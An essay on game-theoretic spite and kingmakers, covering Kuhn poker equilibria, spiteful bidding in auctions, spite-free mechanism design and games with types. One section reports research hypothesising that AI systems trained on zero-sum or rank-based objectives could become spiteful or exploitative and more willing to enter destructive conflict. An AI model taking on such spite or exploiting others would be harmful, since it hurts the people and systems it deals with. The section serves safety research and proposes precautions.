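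If a player's payoff is always either 0 or 1 and its security level is above 0, an equilibrium can give it at most its security level times the number of options it has. Suppose Alice has *k* options. Since her security level is above 0, every combination of her opponents' moves leaves her at least one winning option. If she chooses uniformly at random, she wins with probability at least 1/*k*, so she can guarantee at least 1/*k*. An equilibrium can't give her more than 1, which is at most *k* times what she can guarantee.

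A second game reaches this limit. Alice and Bob each choose heads or tails, and Charlie chooses between two rules. Under the first rule, Bob wins if the choices match and Alice wins if they differ. Under the second, Charlie wins if both choose heads, and Alice wins otherwise. In every equilibrium Charlie chooses the second rule and Alice wins for certain, though she can guarantee herself only a ½ chance of winning. In one of these equilibria, Alice and Bob both choose tails. Charlie could then switch to the first rule and make Bob the winner without reducing his own chance of winning. The game has no quasi-strict equilibrium.

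If payoffs are 0 or 1, a player with two options gives up at most half of its equilibrium payoff by playing a maximin strategy. There is no such limit if second place is worth something. Brandt and colleagues describe a game whose only equilibrium gives one player ½, although that player can guarantee only the value of second place. If second place is worth 0.01, the ratio of these two payoffs, called the price of cautiousness, is 50. However, the opponent who could hold that player to second place would lose a quarter of a point by doing so, so this case depends less on an indifferent player. Brandt and colleagues conclude that a maximin strategy may be prudent when payoffs are 0 or 1 and the player has few options.

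### Free transfers in three-player Kuhn poker

Losers in a single-winner game are indifferent because every losing result has the same payoff. Poker payoffs are in chips, so a player always has something to gain or lose, but one player can still be free to decide how much another loses.

In three-player Kuhn poker, each player puts one chip in the pot and receives one card from a four-card deck of Jack, Queen, King and Ace. Player 1 acts first and may check or bet one more chip. If player 1 checks, player 2 has the same choice, and if player 2 also checks, so does player 3. Once someone bets, each of the others in turn must call, by matching the bet, or fold. Nobody can raise. The highest card among the players who haven't folded wins the pot.

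In three-player Kuhn poker, a set of strategies for all players has 48 probabilities, because each of the three players has four possible cards and four betting situations. Szafron, Gibson and Sturtevant (2013), in *A Parameterized Family of Equilibrium Profiles for Three-Player Kuhn Poker*, noted that obvious good play determines 21 of them. For example, a player should never call with a Jack and should always call with an Ace. They found patterns in solutions that a self-play algorithm had produced from different random starts, then proved that a family of strategies are equilibria. They left open whether the game has other equilibria.

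Player 1 uses the same strategy throughout the family. It always checks first and later calls any bet with an Ace. With a King, it calls half the time if player 2 has bet and player 3 has folded. Otherwise it folds. Player 3 calls a bet only with an Ace. If the others check, it always bets an Ace and sometimes bluffs with a Jack or Queen.

Player 2 has more freedom. After player 1 checks, it may bluff with a Jack or Queen up to a quarter of the time. To stay in equilibrium, it must also adjust some other choices, such as how often it bets an Ace. If *b* is the larger of its two bluffing probabilities, the payoffs in chips per hand are:

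| | General formula | *b* = 0 | *b* = ¼ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 | −(½ + *b*)/24 | −1/48 | −1/32 |
| Player 2 | −½/24 | −1/48 | −1/48 |
| Player 3 | (1 + *b*)/24 | 1/24 | 5/96 |

Player 2 can therefore increase player 1's loss by half, from 1/48 to 1/32 of a chip per hand, and all of the extra loss goes to player 3. Over a thousand hands, player 1 loses about 31 chips instead of 21, while player 2 loses about 21 either way. All of these combinations are equilibria. Player 1 has only one strategy within the family, so it can't protect itself by choosing a different equilibrium.

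The 24 possible deals show where the chips go. Suppose player 3 bluffs only with a Queen, as it does in the simplest part of the family. Player 2 holds each card in six of the deals. The table shows how many chips each player gains or loses in total over those six deals if player 2 bets instead of checking:

| Player 2's card | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jack | +2 | 0 | −2 |
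| Queen | +1 | 0 | −1 |
| Ace | −1 | 0 | +1 |

When player 2 bets an Ace, player 1 sometimes calls with a King, and player 3 can no longer make a bluff that would have lost money. When player 2 bluffs, player 3 folds some Kings that would have won, and player 1 wins more with an Ace. Player 2 breaks even on each of these changes.

In equilibrium, player 2 bluffs with a Jack with probability *j* and with a Queen with probability *q*, and it bets an Ace with probability 2(*j* + *q*). Over the 24 possible deals, player 3 gains 2(*j* + *q*) − 2*j* − *q* = *q* chips, and player 1 loses the same amount. When *q* is at its maximum of ¼, player 3 gains 1/96 of a chip per hand.

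The equilibrium conditions keep this amount small. If player 2 ignores them while the others keep to their strategies, the amount can be much larger. Always betting an Ace and never bluffing would increase player 1's loss to 1/16 of a chip per hand. Always bluffing with a Jack or Queen and never betting an Ace would turn player 1's loss into a gain of 5/48. Player 2 still loses 1/48 in both cases. The others could improve their results by adapting, but they would first have to work out what player 2 was doing from the few cards they see.

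### When three equilibrium strategies do not fit

Kuhn poker has the same problem as the lemonade game. In an example by Szafron and colleagues, each player uses a strategy from a different equilibrium. Player 2's strategy suits a player 3 who bluffs with a Jack, so player 2 calls with a Queen one time in eight when player 3 bets and player 1 folds, to catch a bluff. But the player 3 in this example bluffs only with a Queen, so when player 2 holds the Queen, player 3 bets only with an Ace, and each call loses another chip.

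Player 2 now loses 1/32 of a chip per hand instead of 1/48, and player 3 gains the difference, though no player has acted out of spite or indifference. Player 1 loses 1/48 of a chip per hand.

Some strategies are safer than others. Player 2 can keep its loss to 1/48 by bluffing equally often with a Jack and a Queen, and player 3 can secure a gain of at least 1/24 by never bluffing with a Jack. Player 1 has no safer alternative. Ganzfried and colleagues chose their Kuhn poker agent's strategy for this kind of robustness, but these guarantees depend on everyone else playing a strategy from the family.

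Computing equilibria faster won't solve this problem. *Variable Bound Tightening for Nash Equilibrium Computation in Multiplayer Imperfect-Information Games* (Ganzfried, 2026) tested eight versions of a method, and all of them found an equilibrium of the full game in under 17 seconds. An earlier version had failed to find one in 24 hours. But a player who has computed an equilibrium still doesn't know which one the others have chosen, or whether they are playing one at all.

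### Alliances and repeated play

John Billingham solved smaller versions of the game for pots of different sizes. In *Simplified three player Kuhn poker* (Billingham, 2018), players 1 and 2 must check, so only player 3 can bet. With a pot of 5, player 3 can move profit between the other two by changing how often it bluffs. With a pot of about 6.77 or more, player 1 can move profit from player 2 to player 3 if player 3 bluffs only with a Jack.

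Player 1 does this by sometimes calling with a Queen. When player 3 is bluffing and player 2 holds a King, player 1's call makes player 2 fold, so player 1 wins a pot that player 2 would have won. When player 3 has an Ace, player 1 loses a chip by calling. At the equilibrium bluffing rate, player 1's gains and losses cancel out, but player 2 is worse off. With a pot of 8, player 1 can call with a Queen up to one time in six, which costs player 2 an average of 1/144 of a chip per hand.

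Billingham points out that players who rotate through the seats could form an alliance. Whenever one of them had a choice that didn't affect its own payoff, it would use that choice to help its partner. The third player would also have that seat a third of the time and could retaliate. In one of his examples, with a pot of 5, player 1 can call with a King without changing its own payoff, which moves profit from player 3 to player 3's ally, player 2. In a zero-sum game, if player 1's payoff stays the same, so does the other players' total, so this kind of retaliation can't hurt partners who share their winnings.

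Billingham also asked whether players who adjust their strategies over time would settle into an equilibrium. He used an even simpler game with three decisions: how often player 3 bluffs with a Jack, how often player 1 calls with a King, and how often player 2 calls with a Queen. When the pot is above about 6.77, the game has three equilibria. In one, player 2 sometimes calls with a Queen and player 1 never calls with a King. In another, player 1 sometimes calls with a King and player 2 never calls with a Queen. Once the pot is above 7, the safest equilibrium strategy for each of these two players is to leave the calling to the other. If both do this, neither calls with these hands, and player 3 can profit by bluffing more.

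In his first model of repeated play, each player sees the others' probabilities and gradually changes its own to earn more. Play cycles: player 3 bluffs more, an opponent calls more, player 3 bluffs less, and the opponent then calls less. In a more realistic model, players estimate one another's probabilities from recent hands. Slow adjustment keeps them near an equilibrium, but faster adjustment can cause large swings that benefit player 3 and hurt the others.

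*Full street simplified three player Kuhn poker* (Billingham, 2017) studies a fuller version of the game with eleven decisions. Any player may bet, but a player with a Jack must always check or fold. In the simulations, play never settled into an equilibrium. Depending on the pot, it cycled or moved chaotically for a long time.

This instability is only limited evidence about kingmakers. Similar models also produce cycles in rock-paper-scissors, which has only two players. In the eleven-decision game, each player's average profit stayed close to what it would have earned in an equilibrium, even while the strategies kept changing. Players in these models also change strategies only to earn more, so an indifferent player never uses its power over the others.

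### Would a small cost remove the power?

One objection is that this power depends on exact ties. If one option became slightly worse for the player, the player would no longer be indifferent and might lose this power. Economists call this a knife-edge result because it holds only when the numbers are exactly right.

The fuller Billingham game gives the objection some support. With a pot of 3, it has the same equilibrium payoffs as Szafron and colleagues' family, and player 2 can make the same transfer without lowering its own payoff. But a player can move profit between the others and stay in equilibrium only when the pot is exactly 3, 3.5 or 5, so a pot of 3.1 rules this out.

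A general theorem also supports the objection. If the payoffs for every combination of strategies can vary independently, almost every game has a finite number of equilibria, so a player has no continuous range of equilibria to move along like the one player 2 has in Kuhn poker. *Determinacy of Equilibrium in Outcome Game Forms* (Litan, Marhuenda and Sudhölter, 2014) traces the theorem to two independent proofs from 1971.

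But the rules of a game often prevent payoffs from varying independently. In a single-winner game, for example, every combination of moves that makes Alice the winner gives her the same payoff. *On the Generic Finiteness of Equilibrium Outcome Distributions in Game Forms* (Govindan and McLennan, 2001) showed that under such restrictions, with three or more players, a continuous range of equilibrium results can persist despite small changes in how much the players value each outcome.

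Litan and colleagues found a simpler example with three players and three outcomes, *a*, *b* and *c*. Suppose the players value them as follows:

| | *a* | *b* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Player 2 | 1 | 0 | ½ |
| Player 3 | 1 | ½ | 0 |

Player 1 has four options and the others have two each. In the relevant equilibria, players 2 and 3 each choose between their options with equal probability, and *a* happens half the time whatever player 1 does. The other half of the time, two of player 1's options lead to *b* and the other two lead to *c*. Player 1 can shift its probabilities so that player 2's payoff falls from ⅔ to 7/12 while player 3's rises from 7/12 to ⅔. Player 1's own payoff stays at ½ throughout the shift, and the players remain in equilibrium. If player 1 valued *b* slightly more than *c*, the others would randomise with slightly different odds, and player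 1 would be indifferent again.

In equilibrium, a player randomises between options only if the others' strategies make those options equally good. If the payoff from one option falls slightly, the probabilities that the others must use usually change, and the player stays indifferent.

So a player can still harm others without lowering their own payoff even when only one equilibrium remains. With a pot of 3.1 in the fuller Billingham game, player 2 bets an Ace half the time in the only equilibrium. Billingham's payoff formulas imply that if player 2 always bet it and nobody else adapted, player 1's loss would rise from about 0.034 to 0.054 of a chip per hand, while player 2's payoff wouldn't change. The three strategies would no longer be an equilibrium, but only because the other players could gain by changing theirs.

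The objection is stronger for pure equilibria, where a small drawback to an action can decide whether a losing player takes it. But the drawback may lead the player away from the equilibrium. Suppose that raising a hand in Alice's game takes a little effort. Bob is going to lose anyway, so he lowers his hand to save the effort, and Charlie wins. Alice would then raise hers, Bob would respond by raising his, and Alice would lower hers. This brings them back to where they started, so the game no longer has a pure equilibrium.

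Suppose instead that Bob loses one hundredth of a win by lowering his hand. He now prefers to leave it up, and Alice's equilibrium is safe from him as long as he cares only about his own payoff and nobody can influence him. The loss would also stop a player with *lexicographic* spite, who harms others only when he loses nothing by it. But Charlie would gain a whole win if Bob lowered his hand, so he could give Bob two hundredths and leave them both better off. Alice might then have to give Bob something to keep it up. Players who meet repeatedly can return favours instead of paying money, as in Billingham's alliances.

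Bob could also threaten to lower his hand unless Alice pays him. When lowering it doesn't affect his own payoff, he loses nothing by carrying out the threat. When it would leave him worse off and they play only once, Alice can refuse, because a self-interested Bob would rather leave his hand up. If they play many times, he may accept the small loss once so that she believes him next time.

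## Spite as a preference for others' losses

Bob cared only about his own payoff, so a loss of one hundredth of a win was enough to keep his hand up. If he also minded Alice winning, he might accept that loss and lower his hand. Bob would then be spiteful, and how much of his own payoff he would give up to stop Alice from winning depends on the form his spite takes.

### Two ways to write spite down

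The usual model puts other players' payoffs into a player's utility with a minus sign. Brandt, Sandholm and Shoham (2007), in *Spiteful Bidding in Sealed-Bid Auctions*, assume that bidders want a mixture of their own profit and their competitors' losses. If *pᵢ* is player *i*'s payoff and *a* is a number from 0 to 1, the utility is

(1 − *a*)*pᵢ* − *a* × (the sum of the other players' payoffs).

A player with *a* = 0 is self-interested, and one with *a* = 1 is purely malicious and doesn't care about its own payoff. *The Spite Motive and Equilibrium Behavior in Auctions* (Morgan, Steiglitz and Reis, 2003) instead counts a bidder's own payoff in full and, if a rival wins, subtracts α times the rival's gain. With two players, the models agree when α = *a*/(1 − *a*). A player with α = 0.1 will pay up to 10 cents to make a rival lose a dollar.

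A player with lexicographic spite compares its own payoffs first and looks at other players' payoffs only to break ties. In *Mechanism Design with Spiteful Agents*, Aradhye, Lagziel and Solan (2025) prefer this version for companies because shareholders are usually unwilling to take a loss just to inflict a larger one on a competitor.

If the payoffs in a game always add up to the same total *T*, a spiteful kingmaker needs a particular target. A player who resents all rivals equally has a utility of (1 − *a*)*pᵢ* − *a*(*T* − *pᵢ*), which simplifies to *pᵢ* − *aT*. Because *aT* is constant, this player behaves exactly like a self-interested one. When Bob lowers his hand, Alice loses a win but Charlie gains one, so general spite gives Bob no reason to do it. If he resents only Alice, any *a* above 0.01 is enough to make him lower it.

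### Motives that look like spite

A player who cares about rank also harms rivals, but only when this could improve its own place. If Ann has 10 points, Ben has 8 and Cal has 3, taking a point from Ann does nothing for Cal's rank. A spiteful player in Cal's position would still take it. A company may also push up a competitor's costs out of self-interest, because a weaker competitor means higher profits later. *Asymmetric Spite in Auctions* (Sharma and Sandholm, 2010) uses the same formula for this strategic motive and for psychological spite, since both produce the same bids.

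Anger at unfair treatment is hard to separate from spite. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money, and both get nothing if the second player refuses. People often refuse low offers, and researchers usually interpret this as punishment for unfairness. *Fair and unfair punishers coexist in the Ultimatum Game* (Brañas-Garza, Espín et al., 2014) examines how people who refused offers divided money when the other person had no say. Some divided it fairly, as people who care about fairness would. Others divided it unfairly, which suggests that they had refused out of spite.

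Punishment meant to deter also differs from spite, because the punisher wants to change future behaviour. Negotiating agents may sanction a promise-breaker to prevent further breaches without caring whether it suffers. *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* (Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) counts vengefulness as a form of spite if the agent wants the harm for its own sake, even if it only wants to harm those who have wronged it. The paper cites evidence that people take revenge on partners they will never meet again, and match a punishment to the offence more than to its deterrent effect.

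### A second-price auction with values of 10 and 6

Auctions are the best-studied setting for spite. In a second-price auction, bidders submit sealed bids, and the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. A self-interested bidder can't do better than bid its true value, because its bid affects whether it wins but not what it pays if it does. Suppose the item is worth 10 to Ann and 6 to Ben. If both bid these values, Ann wins, pays 6 and gains 4.

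If Ben knows Ann's value, he can bid 9.9 instead. Ann still wins, but her gain falls to 0.1. Ben gets nothing either way, and the seller collects the extra 3.9. If both bidders care only about their own payoffs, these bids are also a Nash equilibrium, because Ann would give up 0.1 by letting Ben win and Ben would lose 4 by outbidding her. Like player 2 in Kuhn poker, Ben can move money from one party to another without losing any himself.

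Live Science's *The Science of Spite Explained* describes an experiment by Kimbrough and Reiss in which bidders saw the highest first-round bid before bidding again, so losers could raise the winner's price. Participants tended to be either fully spiteful or not spiteful at all, and they were consistent about 70 per cent of the time.

### What the loser risks

Ben's bid of 9.9 costs him nothing only if Ann bids more. If the item is worth 7 to her and she bids 7, Ben wins and pays 7 for something worth 6 to him, so he loses 1. If she bids 9, he loses 3.

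Suppose Ben knows only that Ann's value is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10, and that she bids honestly. Compared with an honest bid of 6, his options work out on average as follows:

| Ben's bid | Cost to Ben | Cost to Ann |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.05 | 0.35 |
| 8 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| 9 | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| 9.9 | 0.76 | 0.80 |

If Ben cares as much about Ann's losses as about his own gains (α = 1), his best bid is 8. With α = 0.1, it is about 6.36. Any positive α makes some overbidding worthwhile. If Ben bids slightly above 6, he wins at a loss only when Ann's value falls between 6 and his bid, and the loss is small. Ann's value is far more likely to be above his bid, in which case he raises the price she pays.

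When both bidders are spiteful, each has to allow for the other's overbidding. Winning by accident then costs more, so Ben bids less aggressively than he would against an honest Ann. With values from 0 to 10, Morgan and colleagues' equilibrium bid for a player with value *v* is

((1 + α)*v* + 10α)/(1 + 2α).

The formula is the same for any number of bidders. A bidder with a value of 10 bids honestly, because nobody has a higher value and there is no winner to hurt. In a first-price auction, where the winner pays its own bid, two equally spiteful bidders each bid (1 + α)*v*/(2 + α). The formulas give these results for two bidders:

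| α | Ben's bid, second-price | Ben's bid, first-price | Seller's average revenue, second-price | Seller's average revenue, first-price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.00 | 3.00 | 3.33 | 3.33 |
| 0.1 | 6.33 | 3.14 | 3.89 | 3.49 |
| 0.5 | 7.00 | 3.60 | 5.00 | 4.00 |
| 1 | 7.33 | 4.00 | 5.56 | 4.44 |

Brandt, Sandholm and Shoham found that if bidders are even slightly spiteful, a second-price auction earns the seller more than a first-price auction. The two earn the same only if all bidders are self-interested or all are purely malicious.

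Sharma and Sandholm point out that if some bidders are more spiteful than others, the item may not go to the person who values it most. For example, if Ben has α = 1 and bids 8 against an honest Ann, he will win even when the item is worth 7 to her.

Ann can also retaliate if she knows what Ben is doing. Nishimura, Cason and colleagues (2007), in *Spite and Counter-Spite in Auctions*, studied auctions in which bidders know one another's values, and found that the bidder with the higher value should underbid to counter the other's spite. If Ben bids 9.9, Ann can bid 9.8. She gives up a gain of 0.1, but Ben pays 9.8 and loses 3.8. Ann would do this only if she were at least slightly spiteful. If both have α = 0.1, she would rather let Ben win once his bid passes about 9.64, so he would risk a loss by bidding 9.9.

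People overbid in laboratory auctions, but spite may not be the reason. Morgan and colleagues show that in first-price auctions, their model of spite predicts exactly the same bids as a standard model of risk aversion. Risk aversion can't explain overbidding in second-price auctions, though, because anyone who cares only about their own payoff does best there by bidding their true value. Morgan and colleagues suggest having people bid against machines, since spiteful bidders should then bid less aggressively, while risk-averse bidders should bid the same as before.

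### Auctions that give spite no opening

Spite has also been an issue in real auctions. In Israel's 2020 auction of 5G frequencies, the Cellcom group paid 30 per cent more than the Pelephone group for a worse bundle. Cellcom's chief executive wrote, "We chose not to hurt the others, and they chose to hurt us". The company appealed on the grounds that the auction's design allowed spiteful bidding, but a court rejected the appeal.

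Aradhye and colleagues asked which auction rules would prevent this. They define a *spite-free Nash equilibrium* as one in which no player can hurt another without either hurting itself or helping someone else. Auction rules satisfy *spite-free incentive compatibility* if honest bidding is such an equilibrium whatever the bidders' values are. They also require that honest bidders never lose money by taking part.

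The second-price auction fails the condition because a loser can raise the winner's price. The usual equilibrium of a first-price auction fails it even without spite. Self-interested bidders with values of 10 and 6 would bid 5 and 3, and on seeing the winning bid, the loser would wish it had bid slightly more than 5 and won.

For a single item, Aradhye and colleagues proved that only *threshold mechanisms* pass. The seller ranks the bidders and sets a price for each in advance, then offers the item in that order until someone accepts. If Ann gets the first offer at a price of 7, she buys and gains 3, and Ben can't affect her price. But if Ben gets the first offer at a price of 5, he buys, even though Ann values the item more.

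This weakness is unavoidable for rules that don't involve chance. The theorem shows that any such rule that passes and ever sells the item must treat some bidders differently and must sometimes sell to someone other than the highest bidder. With chance, a seller could set the same price for everyone and draw their order at random, which would treat bidders alike before the draw and still prevent free spite after it.

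Threshold prices can cost the seller little. With two bidders and values from 0 to 10, the best plan is to ask 6.25 from one bidder and then 5 from the other. This earns 3.91 on average, compared with 4.17 from a second-price auction with honest bidders and the best minimum price. With many bidders, average revenue from threshold prices approaches the highest possible value.

Threshold mechanisms protect only against lexicographic spite. Suppose Ben gets the first offer at 7 and Ann would get the next offer at the same price. By buying, Ben loses 1 and deprives Ann of a gain of 3, so he will buy if his α is above ⅓.

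Selling several items brings back the problem of indifference. Suppose Ann chooses first and would gain nothing from either of two items at the set prices, while Ben would gain from only one of them. Ann can take that item to deny Ben his gain and be no worse off. Aradhye and colleagues found a rule that works when the items are identical and each extra one is worth no more to a bidder than the one before, but they have no general solution. In *Optimal Auctions for Spiteful Bidders*, Tang and Sandholm (2012) instead designed an auction to make as much money as possible from spiteful bidders, which sometimes means paying the losers.

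The definition of a spite-free equilibrium doesn't rule out kingmaking. If payoffs always add up to the same total, a player who hurts one rival without changing its own payoff must help another, so every Nash equilibrium counts as spite-free, including the one in which Alice wins only because Bob keeps his hand up. In their proof, Aradhye and colleagues use a stricter condition that Alice's equilibrium fails: no player may hurt anyone without changing its own payoff, even if someone else benefits. For single-item auctions, the two conditions allow exactly the same rules.

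### How AI systems might become spiteful

Spite is a starting assumption in auction models. Writing for the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies worst-case outcomes from AI, Macé and colleagues suggest four ways a machine-learning system might acquire it.

Spite can work as a commitment. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other, and each wants the other to swerve. A driver who enjoys hurting the other is more likely to keep going, so an opponent who knows this has more reason to swerve. Training that rewards good results could therefore favour spite without rewarding it directly, but only if opponents can tell that an agent is spiteful.

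Developers can also reward spite directly if they keep whichever agent scores highest in a group, because lowering the others' scores then helps an agent as much as raising its own. In two-player zero-sum games, spite and self-interest lead to the same play, so the reward can't favour one goal over the other. The two goals produce different behaviour only when the agent moves to a setting where both sides can gain.

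A system may also learn spite from people. If it imitates humans who retaliate even when they gain nothing, it may develop a preference for retaliation. Human negotiators also tend to overestimate how far one side's gain is the other's loss, and a system trained on their behaviour might learn the same bias.

Finally, a system may generalise badly from its training. For example, agents may learn to cooperate because each would punish any betrayal forever. If the threat works, the punishment never happens, so training never corrects a punishment that is too harsh.

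Developers already use the kind of training that worries Macé and colleagues. *SPIRAL* (2025) trains language models through self-play on zero-sum games to improve their reasoning, and *GameSmith* (2026) scales up this approach with computer-generated games. Neither is evidence that the models become spiteful. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) found that ordinary reinforcement learning with several agents made language models opportunistic and willing to exploit others, but this is self-interest rather than spite. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* (2025) mentions experiments on whether training on constant-sum games leads to spite, but the group had not yet published them. For now, the four mechanisms are plausible hypotheses.

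Macé and colleagues propose fairly easy precautions. Developers could select agents by each agent's own score instead of its rank, replace zero-sum games with tasks that teach the same skills, and filter spiteful behaviour out of human examples. They focus on preferences because agents tend to protect their goals, so a system that starts out without spite may stay that way even if developers fail to align it in other respects. They are unsure whether this would work, since nobody can yet reliably predict how early training shapes a system's final goals.

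### What spite does to bargaining

Suppose Ann and Ben have 10 to divide and get nothing if they can't agree. A self-interested Ben would accept any positive amount. If he instead values a split at his own share minus α times Ann's, he will accept a share *x* only if *x* − α(10 − *x*) is at least 0. He therefore needs at least 10α/(1 + α), which is 3.33 when α is ½.

If both have α = ½, each needs at least 3.33, so there is less room for a deal. With α = 1, only an equal split will satisfy both. If α is any higher, no split will, and both get nothing. Uncertainty can cause a breakdown at much lower values of α. If Ann doesn't know that Ben is spiteful and offers him 2, he refuses and they both lose out.

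Macé and colleagues make the same argument about conflict between powerful AI systems. A spiteful system is less averse to destructive conflict because its opponent suffers too, and it values winning more because the opponent ends up with less. Spite could also keep well-aligned systems from forming alliances against misaligned ones. A system that values harm for its own sake might cause harm even when there is nothing to fight over.

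The example also shows why some spite can be useful. Ann has to offer Ben at least 3.33 if she knows his α is ½, but she can offer him almost nothing if she knows he isn't spiteful. Removing spite from an AI system could therefore leave it with worse deals, which would be bad if the system was acting for people and its rivals were not.

Macé and colleagues accept this risk but think reducing spite is still moderately more likely to help than to hurt. They argue that other systems may not know how spiteful an AI is, or may have committed to a bargaining strategy regardless. They also expect the precautions to matter most when alignment has failed, when there is less reason to want the AI to get good deals. The point about what other systems know is reasonable, but it also weakens part of their case for concern. If others can't detect spite, it doesn't work as a commitment, and training is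 less likely to favour it for that reason.

An agent can also deter exploitation without spite. If Ben is self-interested and expects to bargain with Ann again, he can refuse a low offer now to get better ones later, as with Bob's threat to lower his hand.

### Spite in evolutionary models

Researchers use evolutionary models to study how spite could survive when it lowers the spiteful player's own payoff. These models usually represent spite as a fixed ultimatum-game strategy of making low offers but accepting only high ones. Two players with this strategy can't make a deal with each other, so spite looks like a losing strategy.

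In *Prejudice driven spite*, Patra, Zephania and Chakraborty (2025) found that prejudice can change this. In their simulations, offers and demands are either 0.1 or 0.5 of the sum. Prejudiced players adjust these amounts to favour one another and disadvantage everyone else. Once the adjustment reaches 0.2, half the gap between the two amounts, a prejudiced player's low offer is enough to meet another's reduced demand. Spiteful players can then make deals within their own group while still offering outsiders too little, and spite suddenly becomes the dominant strategy.

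Spite can also lead to fairness. Earlier work found that when players mostly meet others unlike themselves, spite emerges and fair behaviour evolves through it. Patra, Mandal and Chakraborty (2026), in *Stochastic ultimatum game*, describe another route, using a game where two players repeatedly negotiate over a resource that can regrow, such as a fishery. Each deal uses up some of the resource, while a refusal lets it recover. If the resource grows slowly, spite dominates when it is depleted. The resulting refusals let it recover, and fair deals then become more common.

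This benefit depends on the assumption that a slow-growing resource recovers only when negotiations fail. If the players could agree to harvest less, they wouldn't need spite to save it. The models also select strategies by their payoffs and don't represent what players want, so a self-interested player who refuses an offer to get a better one later would count as spiteful.

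## Players with unknown or unmodelled goals

In the auctions, Ben wanted money, Ann's losses or some mixture of the two. A player may also have a goal that nobody has thought of. Suppose Bob's employer has told him never to raise his hand, for reasons unrelated to the game. Alice can't tell whether Bob has this instruction until the hands go up, and by then she has lost. To prepare for this, she could list the goals Bob might have and estimate how likely each one is, or she could assume nothing about his goals and work out how much harm he could do.

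### Games with types

John Harsanyi showed in 1967 how to analyse a game using such a list. *Lower Bounds on Implementing Robust and Resilient Mediators* (Abraham, Dolev and Halpern, 2007) gives the definition for games in which all players move once, at the same time. Chance first assigns each player a *type*, which can affect what the player wants. Players know their own types and how likely each combination of types is, but not one another's types. A strategy specifies an action for each type the player might have.

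In the hand-raising game, let *p* be the probability that Bob is the type who never raises his hand. An ordinary Bob raises his, and Charlie keeps his down. If Alice keeps hers down, she wins when Bob is ordinary, which has probability 1 − *p*. If she raises it, she wins only when Bob is the type who never raises his, which has probability *p*. She should therefore keep her hand down if *p* is below ½. When *p* is 0.1, this wins 90 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if she tosses a coin. But the calculation assumes that the ordinary Bob keeps his hand up, and he is still a kingmaker.

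A player's type can represent any goal. Babaioff, Kleinberg and Papadimitriou (2008) note in *Congestion Games with Malicious Players* that game theorists often answer complaints about irrational behaviour by calling irrational people "rational players with very strange utility functions". They reply that this answer doesn't help with standard games such as auctions, where the analyst has already fixed what players want.

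This approach also requires the analyst to think of every type in advance and give each a probability, which soft-max^n, for example, doesn't need. The players have to agree on these probabilities and know that they agree.

### How a rare type changes everyone's play

A type can matter even when it is very unlikely. The classic demonstration is *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues, 1982). In each round of the game, Ann and Ben choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets *a* (more than 1) and the other gets *b* (less than 0).

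If the number of rounds is fixed, self-interested players should never cooperate. They will both defect in the last round, so they have nothing to lose by defecting in the round before, and so on back to the start. In experiments, though, people often cooperate for a while and earn more.

Kreps and colleagues suppose that Ben sees a small probability *δ* that Ann can only play tit-for-tat, which means cooperating first and then copying Ben's previous move. Ann is in fact self-interested, but she has a reason to act like the other type:

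- If she defects when tit-for-tat would cooperate, Ben learns that she is self-interested. Both then defect for the rest of the game, so she gets at most *a* from that point on.
- With *n* rounds left and Ben's last move cooperative, he can expect at least *δn* + *b*. He can cooperate until Ann defects and then defect for good. This earns him *n* against tit-for-tat and costs him at most one bad round otherwise.
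- If Ann plays tit-for-tat, her total stays within *a* − *b* of Ben's, so she also does well when many rounds are left.

Kreps and colleagues combine these amounts to show that Ann will play tit-for-tat as long as more than 2 + (2*a* − 4*b*)/*δ* rounds remain. Some equilibria still include early defections, but for each of these, another equilibrium is better for both players. If those equilibria are excluded, neither player defects until the number of rounds remaining is at most one more than this threshold.

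If *a* is 1.5, *b* is −1 and *δ* is 10 per cent, the players cooperate until at most 73 rounds are left, which is at least the first 927 rounds of a 1,000-round game. If *δ* is only 1 per cent, they still cooperate for at least the first 297. The true numbers are probably higher, because the bound is loose. For example, if Ben were certain that Ann played tit-for-tat, he should defect only in the last round, but the bound would allow defections in the last ten.

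The type can matter even if nobody believes in it. Suppose Ben knows that Ann is self-interested, but Ann isn't sure that he knows. She will still play tit-for-tat in the hope of fooling him, and he will pretend to be fooled because he gains from it too. Players' beliefs about one another's beliefs can therefore change the result completely.

The unusual type's preferences also matter. Suppose the unusual Ann, instead of playing tit-for-tat, enjoys mutual cooperation more than taking advantage of Ben. If everyone knows that Ben is self-interested, the only equilibrium is for both to defect throughout. If each player might be this type, there is an equilibrium in which they cooperate until near the end, but also one in which they defect from the start. Later theorists showed that, with a suitable choice of type, almost any result that gives both players more than their security levels can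 be an equilibrium of a long enough game. An analyst who doesn't know which unusual types exist therefore can't predict much about how the game will go.

The basic idea has some experimental support. *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (1993) varied whether people could build a reputation and how likely they thought their opponents were to be irrational or altruistic. The participants' behaviour strongly supported the theory.

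A reputation for spite can also help a spoiler. Bob's threat to lower his hand unless Alice pays him is hard to believe if he would lose by carrying it out. But if Alice thinks he might be spiteful, a self-interested Bob can gain by acting spitefully in early games and collecting payments later. A few spiteful players could therefore make extortion profitable for self-interested ones.

### Equilibria that assume nothing about the odd player

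*Fault Tolerant Implementation* (Eliaz, 2002) doesn't use probabilities. Eliaz calls a player *faulty* if it doesn't act on the preferences others think it has. It may have made a mistake, want to wreck the arrangement, or care about something else. His example is the Israeli election between Ehud Barak and Ariel Sharon. By his account, Israeli Arabs preferred Barak but stayed home to punish him for mistreating them, even though this helped Sharon.

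Unmodelled goals can also be generous. Halpern points to the file-sharing network Gnutella, where users gained nothing by sharing files and risked lawsuits. Almost 70 per cent of users shared no files, but the top 1 per cent of hosts provided nearly half of all responses.

In a *k-fault-tolerant* equilibrium, each player's strategy is a best reply no matter what any *k* of the other players do, as long as the rest keep to their equilibrium strategies. If *k* is 0, this is a Nash equilibrium. If *k* equals the number of other players, each player's strategy is best no matter what the others do.

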